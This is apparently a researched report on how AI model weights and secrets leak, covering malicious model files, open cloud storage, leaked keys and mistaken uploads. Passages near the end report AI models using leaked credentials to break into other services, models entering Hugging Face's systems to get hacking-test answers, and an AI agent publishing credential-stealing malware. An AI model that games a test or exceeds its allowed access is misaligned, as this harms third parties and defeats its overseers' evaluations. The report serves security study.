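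Both projects have fixed the flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regards `safe_mode` as a reliable security barrier. "Models are code," it wrote. That is true of formats that can describe a whole model, and it is a sensible rule for a complete repository, but it goes too far for a safetensors file on its own, which can describe only numbers.

The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models. On average, respondents rated their comfort with loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with `safe_mode` off and 7.8 with it on. The share who worried about malicious code fell from 83% to 15%. The survey was small, and the researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not hold more widely. Even so, many respondents clearly assumed the option was as safe as its name suggests.

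### Scanners and restricted loaders

Two kinds of tool can protect people who have to open pickle files. A scanner searches a file for functions known to be dangerous and warns the user, so it tends to miss new attacks. A restricted loader opens the file but allows only functions on an approved list, which tends to block unusual but legitimate models.

Kellas and colleagues compared four tools on 84 malicious and 252 legitimate models. Their own restricted loader, PickleBall, analyzes each library's source code to work out what that library's models need.

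| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Legitimate models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the model load | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0% | 20.2% |

PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, stopped every attack in the test but also blocked 95 legitimate models, or 37.7% of them. That percentage depends heavily on which libraries the researchers chose, because all 95 models came from four of the 16 libraries, and more than half came from one, a popular library for recognising objects in images. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% had at least one file that the loader would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

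Blocking legitimate models can also make users less safe. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned off PyTorch's restriction so their models would load. Their users then had to rely on scanners and their own judgment.

Because malicious files are rare, most of a scanner's warnings can be false. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 files are malicious. At ModelScan's error rates, a scanner would catch about 89 of them and flag about 6,300 harmless files, so nearly 99% of its warnings would be false. The real figure seems to be similar. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face are wrongly flagged. People who see that many false warnings may start to ignore them.

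Ohayon and colleagues trained a scanner, SafePickle, to recognise malicious files from the mix of instructions in them. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 90% on their collection of 727 files, compared with 7% to 63% for existing scanners. On Kellas and colleagues' collection, SafePickle scored 81% and PickleBall 76%. However, ModelScan's F1 on that collection was about 86%, based on the results in the table above, so SafePickle's advantage may depend on the files in the test.

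Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the most serious result. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded examples of the attacks they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. It also labeled harmless Keras models with a custom step "Unsafe". Hugging Face may have improved its scanners since then, but a "Safe" label can mean that no scanner supported the file's format.

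### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal information from text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that within weeks someone had copied the model's description into a Hugging Face repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The repository reached first place on the site's list of trending models.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake repository whose instructions matched the original's except that they told users to run a script. The script appeared to load a model while it downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The malware was not in the weights, so neither safetensors nor a restricted loader would have stopped it.

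The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked computer-generated. Nobody has published a count of the people who ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account that contained nearly the same script.

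Attackers have continued to use fake models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from November 24, 2026, in which an AI agent published a credential-stealing program disguised as a model. The agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its own access key. Hugging Face showed no warning for a second fake from the same account, which contained no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog, the security company that discovered them, found no evidence of real victims.

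HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake Privacy Filter script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it, including those for cloud services. At an AI company, one of those cloud keys might give access to the storage bucket that holds the company's private weights.

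## Cloud storage left open and keys left in public

An outsider often doesn't need to steal a key to read a company's cloud storage, because someone at the company has opened a bucket to everyone, shared a link that covers too much, or published a working key by accident. AI companies have exposed large amounts of data in these ways, although most publicly known cases involved data other than secret weights.

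### How a bucket handles a request

Suppose a company keeps a model's six shards in an Amazon S3 bucket, and a program asks to read the first one. S3 handles the request roughly as follows:

1. S3 works out who is asking. An account holder's program signs its request with an access key, while a stranger's request may have no signature. Most services from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, need to know who is asking. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, S3 is one of the few that allow some anonymous requests.
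2. S3 checks a group of settings called Block Public Access, which can forbid public access whatever the other rules permit. They can cover a bucket, an account or a whole organisation, and where they differ, AWS applies the most restrictive.
3. S3 collects the other rules that bear on the request. AWS's *How Amazon S3 authorizes a request* lists policies for users, a policy for the bucket, and access control lists, which are an older kind of rule for buckets and single files.
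4. S3 applies those rules. The user's own account must permit the request, and so must the owner of the bucket and the file. If the user works for the owner, one permission can satisfy both. A rule that explicitly forbids the request outweighs any rule that permits it.
5. If S3 finds no valid permission, it refuses the request with the error "403 Forbidden".

S3 therefore refuses a stranger unless someone has written a rule that lets strangers in. Such a rule can be very short. This one, from a bucket policy, lets anyone on the internet read every file in a bucket:

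```
{"Effect":"Allow","Principal":"*","Action":"s3:GetObject","Resource":"arn:aws:s3:::example-bucket/*"}
```

The first asterisk stands for anyone. The second stands for every file in the bucket, including files added later. If an employee writes this rule to share a public dataset, and a colleague saves private weights in the same bucket a year later, the weights become public without anyone changing a setting.

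The rule permits reading files but not listing them. Listing a bucket means retrieving the names of its files, and S3 requires a separate permission for it. A stranger with that permission can search the bucket for names ending in `.safetensors`, while one who can only read must already know a file's exact name.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, makes the same distinction. It calls its buckets containers and its files blobs. According to Microsoft's *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs*, Azure refuses all anonymous requests by default. An owner can allow them at one of two levels, described in Microsoft's *Set Container ACL*. At the "blob" level, strangers can read files but not list them. At the "container" level, they can do both.

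Turning off bucket listing protects weight files less than it protects most files, because their names are predictable. A stranger who knows the bucket and folder could guess the standard name `model.safetensors.index.json`, and that file lists every shard's name. Published code and documentation often mention both the bucket and the folder.

### Signed links

A signed link is a web address with access permission built in. Companies use signed links to share files with people who have no account on their cloud service. Azure's version is the shared access signature (SAS).

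To share files from Azure storage by link, an employee chooses which files the link covers, what its holder may do with them, and when it expires. A program adds these terms to the address, then uses the storage account's secret key to compute a signature from them. When someone opens the link, Azure checks the signature against the terms. If someone changes the expiry date without the key, the signature no longer matches. Azure does not check who is using the link, so a stranger who finds it has the same access as the intended recipient.

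A link can give access to one file or to a whole storage account, which can hold many buckets. It can allow only reading, or also writing and deleting, and it can stay valid for decades.

Signed links are also hard to track. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the employee's own computer creates the signature for the most common type, an account SAS. Azure keeps no record of these links, so an administrator cannot list them. The storage account still appears completely private in its settings.

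Revoking an account SAS means replacing the key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. Azure can revoke links for a single container without replacing the account's key, as Microsoft (2023) points out, if those links are tied to a policy stored on Azure's servers, but an account SAS cannot use such a policy.

### Microsoft's open storage account

Microsoft's AI research division kept a public GitHub repository called `robust-models-transfer`, with code and models for image recognition. The instructions were to download the models from an Azure URL. That URL contained an account SAS (shared access signature) that gave access to the entire storage account rather than only the models.

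Wiz found the link while searching the internet for misconfigured storage. The account held 38 terabytes of other data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords for Microsoft services, secret keys, and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2020 | A researcher adds the link to GitHub, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021 |
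| October 6, 2021 | Someone replaces it with a link valid until October 6, 2051 |
| June 22, 2023 | Wiz reports the link to Microsoft |
| June 24, 2023 | Microsoft cancels the link |
| August 16, 2023 | Microsoft completes its investigation |
| September 18, 2023 | Both companies publish accounts of the case |

The original link expired after 15 months, as intended, which gave the researchers a chance to reconsider what it covered. They replaced it with one valid for 30 years, apparently to get the downloads working again. If the original link gave as much access as its replacement, the account was open for almost three years.

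The link also gave its holder full control, so a stranger could have deleted or overwritten any file in the account. The models were in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have replaced them with versions containing malicious code. People following Microsoft's instructions would then have downloaded and opened those versions.

Microsoft describes the damage more mildly than Wiz. It says the exposed information belonged to two former employees, included no customer data, and put no other internal services at risk. Both accounts can be correct, since old passwords may no longer have worked, and only Microsoft could check. Neither company reported private model weights among the exposed files, or evidence that anyone besides Wiz had used the link.

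Microsoft regularly scans the full history of its public repositories for exposed secrets. Its scanner had found this link, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. GitHub's scanner at the time flagged Azure links only if they pointed to certain sensitive files, such as disk images and private keys. After the incident, Microsoft extended that check to any link with overly broad permissions or an expiry date too far in the future.

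Two days is a quick response to a report like this one, but copying a model's weights takes much less time. At a steady one gigabit per second, a 140 GB model downloads in about 19 minutes. All 38 terabytes would take about three and a half days.

### Systems that publish by default

Azure and S3 both keep storage private unless someone makes it public. Other systems make every file public until someone restricts access, so forgetting that step can expose files.

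Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that Anthropic kept blog posts, images and documents for its website in a central store that anyone could query without logging in. Every file that staff uploaded was public unless they marked it private, and they seem to have forgotten to do so for some files.

Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge who examined the store for Fortune, counted close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its site. Many were unused banners and logos, but the files also included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, which the draft called Anthropic's most capable so far. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on March 26, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then stopped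 the public from searching the store and retrieving documents, and that it blamed human error in setting up the system.

No one reported that weights were exposed. Anthropic said the files were early drafts and did not involve its AI systems, core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture. That is plausible, because a company is unlikely to keep hundreds of gigabytes of weights in its website's publishing system.

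The exposure did reveal an important model some weeks before Anthropic was ready to announce it, which could have helped a thief choose a target. Nolan also notes that AI coding tools make this kind of mistake easier to find. They can write programs that query a public store, go through thousands of files and work out how the owner names them.

### Open container registries

Companies often run AI models from container images, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs. (These are unrelated to Azure's storage containers.) If a developer puts a model's weights inside an image, anyone who downloads the image gets the weights too. Servers called registries store the images, and a private registry should require a password.

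In *Silent Sabotage*, a survey by the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the public internet's IPv4 addresses, the older and more common type, and found 8,817 supposedly private registries that anyone could read. In 6,259 of them, or 71%, strangers also appeared to have permission to upload images. Trend Micro later described the total as double the number it had observed in 2023.

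The researchers analysed 3,579 registries in detail. They found 480 AI-related images, compared with none in 2023, and extracted 1,453 different models. Some came from companies that sell surveillance systems to cities, including models for recognising faces and detecting traffic offences.

Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a format that stores a model's layers along with its weights. Like a GGUF file, an ONNX file is close to a complete working copy of the model. The image usually also contains the rest of the software needed to run it, so a stranger who downloads the image may be able to run the model with very little work.

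An attacker who also has permission to upload could download an image, change the model's weights slightly and upload the result under the same name. The company's own servers would then run the altered model. Oliveira and Fiser carried out this attack in a test environment. They warn that a model altered to misbehave only on certain inputs could pass ordinary accuracy tests.

The researchers inferred whether each server allowed uploads from how it responded to requests, without uploading anything. An independent researcher they cite tried uploading harmless images and succeeded in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%. The 71% estimate is therefore believable, and may be a little low.

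### Uploading to a stranger's bucket

A company can also lose its weights by sending them to a bucket it does not own. In early 2026, a flaw in the software kit for Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models, exposed Google Cloud customers to this risk. Unit 42 first reported the flaw in *Pickle in the Middle*.

The kit places a customer's model files in a temporary bucket before they reach Vertex AI. If the customer did not choose a bucket, the kit generated a name from the customer's project ID and the data centre's region. Anyone who knew both could predict the name, and project IDs are often public.

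Every bucket on Google Cloud must have a unique name, so an attacker could create the bucket first, in their own account. The kit checked whether a bucket with that name existed but not who owned it, so it uploaded the customer's model to the attacker's bucket. The customer had not misconfigured anything and saw nothing unusual.

At that point the attacker already had a copy of the model. Unit 42's researchers also replaced the uploaded file with a malicious pickle file in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Vertex AI read it. In their demonstration, an automated program finished the swap 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Vertex AI read the replacement about a second later.

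When Vertex AI loaded the file, the hidden code ran and sent the researchers a temporary access key. With that key, they could read files from other models running in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with its trained weights. The researchers did this in their own test environment, so they did not take another customer's model.

The attack worked only if the customer relied on the default name and the temporary bucket did not exist yet. The Hacker News notes that the bucket is often missing when a project is new to Vertex AI in a region.

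Unit 42 found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the kit and reported it on March 5, 2026. Google added a random string to the bucket names on March 31 and a check of the bucket's owner on April 15, in version 1.148.0.

Google had recently dealt with a very similar flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs. OSV's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) attributes that flaw to predictable bucket names, which could have let an outsider steal models. The record dates from February 20, two weeks before Unit 42 reported the flaw in the upload code.

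### Keys in public code

Developers often put an access key in a program while they are testing it, then publish the program without removing the key. Deleting the key afterwards may not help, because a code repository keeps earlier versions.

The harm a leaked key can do depends on what it permits. Some keys only let the holder send questions to a model, while others let the holder download its files.

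| Permission | What a stranger can do | What cancelling the key achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Query a model | Ask questions and keep the answers | Ends the access |
| Download files | Copy the weights | Stops new downloads, but existing copies remain |
| Change files | Replace or delete the weights | Stops further changes, but the owner must check every file |
| Sign links for a storage account | All of the above for files in the account, and create new links | Also breaks the links signed with that key |

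One key can combine several of these permissions. The permission in the last row covers only files, so it would not let the key's holder query a model running on a separate service.

#### A key to about 1,000 private models

Wiz's *Exposure Report* covers the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, except the few with no GitHub presence. Wiz found verified leaks of keys or other secrets at 65% of the companies covered. The study dates from November 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025).

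Wiz assumed that other scanners had already covered the companies' main repositories, so it searched places such as old versions of code, the logs of automatic jobs, snippets that developers had shared, and forks, which are people's own copies of a repository. GitHub may keep a fork's contents available after its owner deletes it. Wiz also searched the personal repositories of employees and contributors. One company had a leak even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub.

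The most serious case for weights involved a company that did not allow Wiz to name it. In a deleted fork, Wiz found a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 of the company's private models. Anyone who can read a private Hugging Face repository can also download its files, so whoever found the token could probably have copied the weights. Its employees had also leaked several keys for Weights & Biases, a service for recording training runs, and these exposed the training data for many private models.

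Some of the thousand private models may have had little value, because companies use private repositories for failed experiments, small test models and copies of public models, as well as for finished products. But a single forgotten key gave access to all the models.

The 65% figure covers every type of secret, and most had nothing to do with weights. For example, keys leaked by LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, gave access to a monitoring service and a list of the organisation's members. At ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, the leaked key was for the company's own service. Wiz sells tools that search for leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming results, but it counted only verified secrets. LangChain and ElevenLabs both fixed their leaks promptly.

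Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. While a warning goes unanswered, the key can remain usable, and other people may have found it too.

#### The xAI key

In 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a key in a GitHub repository. Anyone with the key could query at least 60 private or specially trained models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). These included an unreleased version of Grok, the company's chatbot, and a model named `grok-spacex-2024-11-04`. Some of the models appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

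GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, sent the employee an automatic warning on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team asked GitGuardian to submit the report through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security problems. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub.

This key let people use the models but not download the weights. For almost two months, a stranger could have tried out unreleased models, searched them for memorized private information, or collected their answers to train another model. The models' names also revealed some of xAI's projects. But all use of the models had to go through xAI's service, so the company could have recorded it and could end it by cancelling the key.

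#### Automated searches for keys

Some AI systems can find and use leaked keys without a person directing each step. While reviewing security tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) discovered that the models had found publicly exposed credentials and used them to enter accounts on other companies' services. Four of those accounts, each on a different service, were connected with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The models used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

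The result suggests that an obscure location protects a leaked key less than it used to. An attacker with a capable model could search for keys continuously and use them soon after they appear. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for these tests, so the result does not show how an ordinary user's chatbot behaves.

### Counting exposed models

Nobody has published a reliable count of private weight files that strangers can read. The surveys that exist count related things:

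| Survey | Where it looked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and Fiser | Container registries with no password | 8,817 registries, and 1,453 models in the 3,579 analysed |
| Trend Micro, 2025 | Servers with no password | More than 10,000 running Ollama |
| Wiz, 2025 | GitHub activity of leading AI companies | Verified secrets at 65% of the companies |

Ollama is a program that runs models on the user's own machine. Trend Micro (2025) counted the Ollama servers and also found more than 200 open servers running ChromaDB and 2,000 running Redis, two databases often used with AI applications. People mostly use Ollama for open-weight models, so many of the Ollama servers probably exposed their owners' computing power and conversations more than any secret weights.

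The registry survey comes closest to counting exposed weights, but it has the same problem. A model in an open registry may be a company's own work or an unmodified public model, such as a popular one for detecting objects in photographs. The survey counted 1,453 different models, only some of which would have been private.

The surveys probably miss many exposures. A search for open buckets does not find an overly broad signed link, because the storage account looks private from outside. Wiz found Microsoft's link only because someone had published it. A scan that relies on listing misses buckets where strangers can read files but not list them. Searches of public code miss keys shared in private chats or stored on stolen laptops. A scan also covers a short period, so it can miss a bucket that is open for only an afternoon.

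Researchers also have to stop before they know how much data a stranger could take. Trend Micro found other overly broad Azure links at Microsoft and quotes the company's rules for outside researchers, who may report a suspicious link but may not use it to read data that is not their own. This protects the people whose data is exposed, but it means an outsider may be able to report a link without learning whether it exposes model weights.

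Even a perfect scan can't show whether anyone downloaded an exposed file. Only the owner's logs can show that, and they may not exist. According to Wiz, a company using Azure has to turn on logging for signed links separately for each storage account, and pay more for busy accounts. A company that discovers an old exposure may therefore never find out whether anyone took its files.

### The 2026 breach of Hugging Face

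A model hub holds private weights for thousands of organisations, so an intruder there could reach far more models than one leaked key would expose. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they were inside Hugging Face's live systems from July 11 until the company cut off their access on July 13.

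The available evidence indicates that the intruder did not reach customers' private models. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* of July 16, 2026 that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had not yet finished checking whether customer data was affected.

A fuller report followed on July 27. In a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, Hugging Face said the only customer content accessed was a set of test solutions, stored in five datasets. It found no effect on other customers' models.

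This conclusion comes mainly from Hugging Face, which has an interest in reassuring its customers. But the company had a detailed record of more than 17,000 logged events, and OpenAI contributed to the investigation. The models had also been looking for the solutions, so copying anyone's weights would have served little purpose.

Dubach points out that, besides the five datasets, the intruder reached credentials, a database, several groups of servers and some code repositories. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected and advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

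Holmes, in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism*, reported on earlier research in which Wiz uploaded a model containing malicious code and used it to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The researchers could then read and edit other customers' private models.

Hugging Face also stores keys for its users. In mid-2024, it announced that an intruder might have read some of the secrets kept in Spaces, its service for hosting small AI applications. Tokens stored there could have been exposed even if customers had kept them out of public code. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company cancelled some of the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and notified the people affected.

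## Wrong uploads and copies passed on by recipients

Private weights can leak even when storage buckets are private and access keys are secure. An employee may upload the wrong files to a public site, or upload the right ones before the company has approved their release. Someone who received the files with permission may also pass them on.

### From a training folder to a public repository

Suppose a team has trained a model with 70 billion weights and is about to publish it on Hugging Face. Its working folder might look like this:

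```
nimbus/
  checkpoints/   three mid-training checkpoints   420 GB
  optimizer/     records for resuming training    840 GB
  .env           access keys
  release/       the approved model               140 GB
```

The `optimizer` folder is so large because common training methods keep about 12 extra bytes for every weight. Only the `release` folder should leave the company. An employee can upload it with one command:

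```
hf upload example-org/nimbus-70b nimbus/release
```

If the employee types `nimbus` instead of `nimbus/release`, the command uploads the parent folder, including the unfinished checkpoints and the access keys. The program cannot check which folder the team approved.

Correct and mistaken uploads can look alike in the records because uploading a whole folder is normal practice. Hugging Face's software labels such an upload "Upload folder using huggingface_hub" unless the user writes a different description. The same label appears in OpenAI's official repository for its open-weight model *gpt-oss-120b*, where a single upload added the settings files and the shards together.

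An employee may notice the mistake because the upload takes longer than expected. At one gigabit per second, the approved model takes about 19 minutes to upload and the parent folder about three hours. The command adds all the files to the repository in one step at the end, so an employee who cancels before then publishes nothing. But if the extra material is only a settings file or a small add-on, the upload takes hardly any longer than it should.

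The repository itself may have the wrong visibility setting. If it does not exist yet, the upload command creates it as public unless the employee adds the option `--private` or the organisation has made private repositories its default. The option has no effect on a repository that already exists, so an employee who adds it as a precaution could still be sending files to a public page.

Training software can also upload files automatically. The Transformers library has a `push_to_hub` option that uploads the model to Hugging Face whenever the program saves it. The option is off by default, but some people turn it on as a backup. The repository it creates is public unless a user or organization setting makes it private, so an overnight training run could publish several unfinished checkpoints.

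Suppose the employee notices the mistake after an hour and deletes the checkpoints from the repository. They disappear from the current file list but, like a deleted key, stay in the repository's earlier versions, where anyone can download them. The quickest remedy is to make the whole repository private. The team can then erase the history and the stored files it refers to.

Making a private repository public also exposes its version history. If a team has spent months adding and deleting checkpoints before launch day, all the earlier versions become public, including files that nobody on the team remembers.

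Finally, developers can include weights by mistake when they package a program for distribution. Many packaging tools include everything in a folder except what the developer has told them to leave out. For example, `COPY . .`, a common instruction for building container images, copies the entire working folder except for names listed in an exclusion file. If a colleague saves a checkpoint there under a name the list doesn't cover, the next image will contain it. Deleting the checkpoint in a later build step doesn't remove it from the image, because images are made of layers and the earlier layer still contains the file.

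### Models that appeared before their release

In December 2025, an Nvidia employee uploaded a parent folder to Hugging Face by mistake (LLM Daily, December 12, 2025). The news spread through r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members could see that Nvidia was preparing a model called "Nano", possibly with 30 billion weights.

NVIDIA (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family on December 15, with Nano as the smallest of three sizes. Nano has 31.6 billion weights, according to Winkler in *Innovative and almost completely open-source*. Winkler also describes the upload but does not say how long the folder stayed public or whether anyone kept a copy. The early exposure probably did Nvidia very little harm, since it published the weights and nearly all the training data within days. Exposing the two larger models, Super and Ultra, could have done more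 harm because they were still months from release. A parent folder might easily contain several models from the same family, though neither account places the larger models' files in this one.

OpenAI's first open-weight language models in years also appeared early. Daws (2025) reported on August 1, in *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent*, that outsiders had found traces of models tagged "gpt-oss". TAO Daily's copy of the article names two of the repositories, `yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b` and `yofo-wildflower/gpt-oss-20b`. Both belonged to accounts whose members included OpenAI staff, and both were gone by the time Daws wrote.

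Readers learned from a surviving configuration file that the larger model was a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many groups of weights and uses only a few for any one token. It had 128 such groups. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter read the size of the files off a screenshot as about 65 GB, or about 4.3 bits for each of the model's 120 billion weights. The commenter noted that the size matched what people were saying elsewhere, that OpenAI had trained the model in a 4-bit format.

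OpenAI released the models on August 5. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* includes a sample conversation in which the user mentions the leak and asks the model how many experts it has per layer.

There is no good evidence that anyone kept the early weights. Another commenter in the same discussion asked where to download the model after it was no longer on Hugging Face. At one gigabit per second, copying 65 GB takes almost nine minutes, while a configuration file, which is 377 bytes in OpenAI's official repository, copies almost instantly. A very short exposure can therefore reveal a model's design without leaving enough time to copy its weights.

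Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a doubtful case of a wrong upload. Smol AI's *Qwen + Inference Engine are all you need?* summarises a Reddit post titled "Qwen3 Published 30 seconds ago", which showed several of the models on ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, with the date April 28, 2025. Alibaba named ModelScope as an official download site, along with Hugging Face and GitHub. Many models published on three sites are unlikely to all appear at the same moment, so the Reddit users may have seen the release in progress. The post does not show that Alibaba made a mistake or withdrew any files.

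### WizardLM-2 and the missed safety test

Microsoft's case is better documented and more serious, because the company tried to withdraw a model and failed. On April 15, 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia announced three models. According to WizardLM's *Introducing WizardLM-2*, the weights of the largest and smallest were already on Hugging Face, and the weights of the middle one would follow in the coming days. Microsoft removed the weights within hours. The middle model had not yet been uploaded, so it was not exposed.

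Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to the news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The board tests, among other things, whether a model will produce violent or disturbing content. The Beijing-based researchers skipped this step. In an apology that Android Authority reproduced, they wrote that they had not released a model for months and were "unfamiliar with the new release process".

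That explanation is believable, but it also shows a weakness in Microsoft's process. The company had a rule, a board and a test, yet the researchers could publish without going through any of them. The hub checked that they had permission to upload to Microsoft's account but had no way to tell whether the board had approved the model.

Microsoft withdrew the model after a few hours, but according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The largest version was a further-trained copy of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model with about 141 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 282 GB, which downloads in about 38 minutes at one gigabit per second.

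The hosting company OctoAI had put one of the copies on its commercial service almost as soon as the model came out, and later published its own *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for "WizardLM" would have missed it.

The licence further weakened Microsoft's position. The researchers had released both models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the work. Under its terms, that permission is irrevocable. Microsoft might have argued that the team had no authority to grant the licence, but people who re-uploaded the files could reasonably believe they were allowed to.

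### Early release and the exposure of a private model

Nvidia and OpenAI had already decided to publish their models, so they lost a few days of secrecy and some control over the announcement. Microsoft also planned to publish, but it lost more because, once people had copies, it could no longer change the model or cancel the release if a test went badly.

If a company never meant to publish a model, uploading its weights publicly by mistake has the same consequences as a theft. An employee can cause this with the same command, and perhaps the same mistake, that releases a planned model too early.

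Most of the known accidents involve open-weight models, because their developers regularly run upload commands on the machines where the weights are stored, while developers of closed-weight models rarely need to connect their weights to a public hub. The record is also incomplete. A company that uploads a private checkpoint and removes it ten minutes later has little reason to tell anyone, and outsiders are most likely to notice files with a famous name that they are already waiting for. The lack of a well-documented case is therefore weak evidence that private checkpoints are rarely uploaded by mistake.

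A wrong upload can also harm an open-weight developer, which has private files such as larger unreleased models, versions not yet trained to refuse harmful requests, and add-ons made from customers' data. It often keeps these beside the files it plans to publish. Whether a wrong upload is an early release or a real exposure depends on the file.

### The Claude Code package

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI coding tool. Users install the tool from npm, a public registry of programs written in JavaScript and related languages. They normally receive a compressed version of the code that is hard for people to read.

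A source map is a file that links each piece of compressed code to the original, which helps developers find bugs. It can contain the whole original text. An ordinary update of Claude Code included a source map, and anyone who downloaded the update could extract the readable source.

By default, npm packs everything in the project folder except certain standard exclusions and whatever the developer has chosen to exclude. With an exclusion list, a new kind of file is included in releases until somebody excludes it. The developer can instead list the files to include, which is the idea behind a release manifest. If a project has no exclusion list for npm, npm uses the one for Git, the program that records the project's versions. Once someone adds a list for npm, even an empty one, npm ignores the Git list in that folder, and files that used to be left out may be included in the next release.

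Some programmers blamed Bun, a JavaScript tool that Anthropic had bought, because its users had reported a similar problem. Bun's creator said Bun was not the cause.

No weights leaked. Claude Code sends the user's requests to a Claude model on a server and displays the answers, so the package doesn't need to contain a model. The source code revealed some features that Anthropic had not announced, including a virtual pet called Buddy, and about a thousand copies of the code were soon on GitHub. Skilled programmers could already have worked out much of the code from the compressed version, which limits how much competitors gained.

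The same mistake could expose weights in a product that does include a model. For example, a phone app that recognises speech offline has to contain its model's weights. If the developers keep an older or more capable checkpoint in the same folder, a packaging tool may add that to the app too. The app would work as usual, and the only sign would be a larger download.

### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023, Meta tried to share its LLaMA model with many researchers without making it public. The model came in four sizes, from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers applied for access, and Meta decided case by case. Those it approved received a signed link by email and agreed to use the weights only for non-commercial research.

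Meta announced LLaMA on February 24. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets everyone who downloads a piece of a file pass it on to others. The four model sizes together have about 117 billion weights, which take up 235 GB at 16 bits each. Another person then suggested adding the torrent to Meta's instructions on GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

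The signed link controlled only the first download. After that, each researcher had ordinary files, and only the licence and the researcher's good faith prevented further copying. Meta asked some sites to remove the files, but the torrent had no central server to shut down. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest version of the model on laptops.

Meta had shared LLaMA with only a limited group of people. It had described the model's design and training data in a public paper, so the leak revealed few secrets, but Meta could no longer choose who used the model. In July 2023 it published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted a licence that allowed most commercial uses. It is unclear how much the leak influenced that decision.

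The second leak came from a smaller group of recipients. In late January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a model called `miqu-1-70b` to Hugging Face in GGUF format, compressed to several sizes, the largest about 49 GB. People who tried it noticed its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, a model the French company Mistral offered only through its service.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The company had made the model by further training Llama 2, to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had since moved on to better models. Mensch presented the leak as minor. He had an obvious interest in doing so, but Mistral also left the files online, which fits his account.

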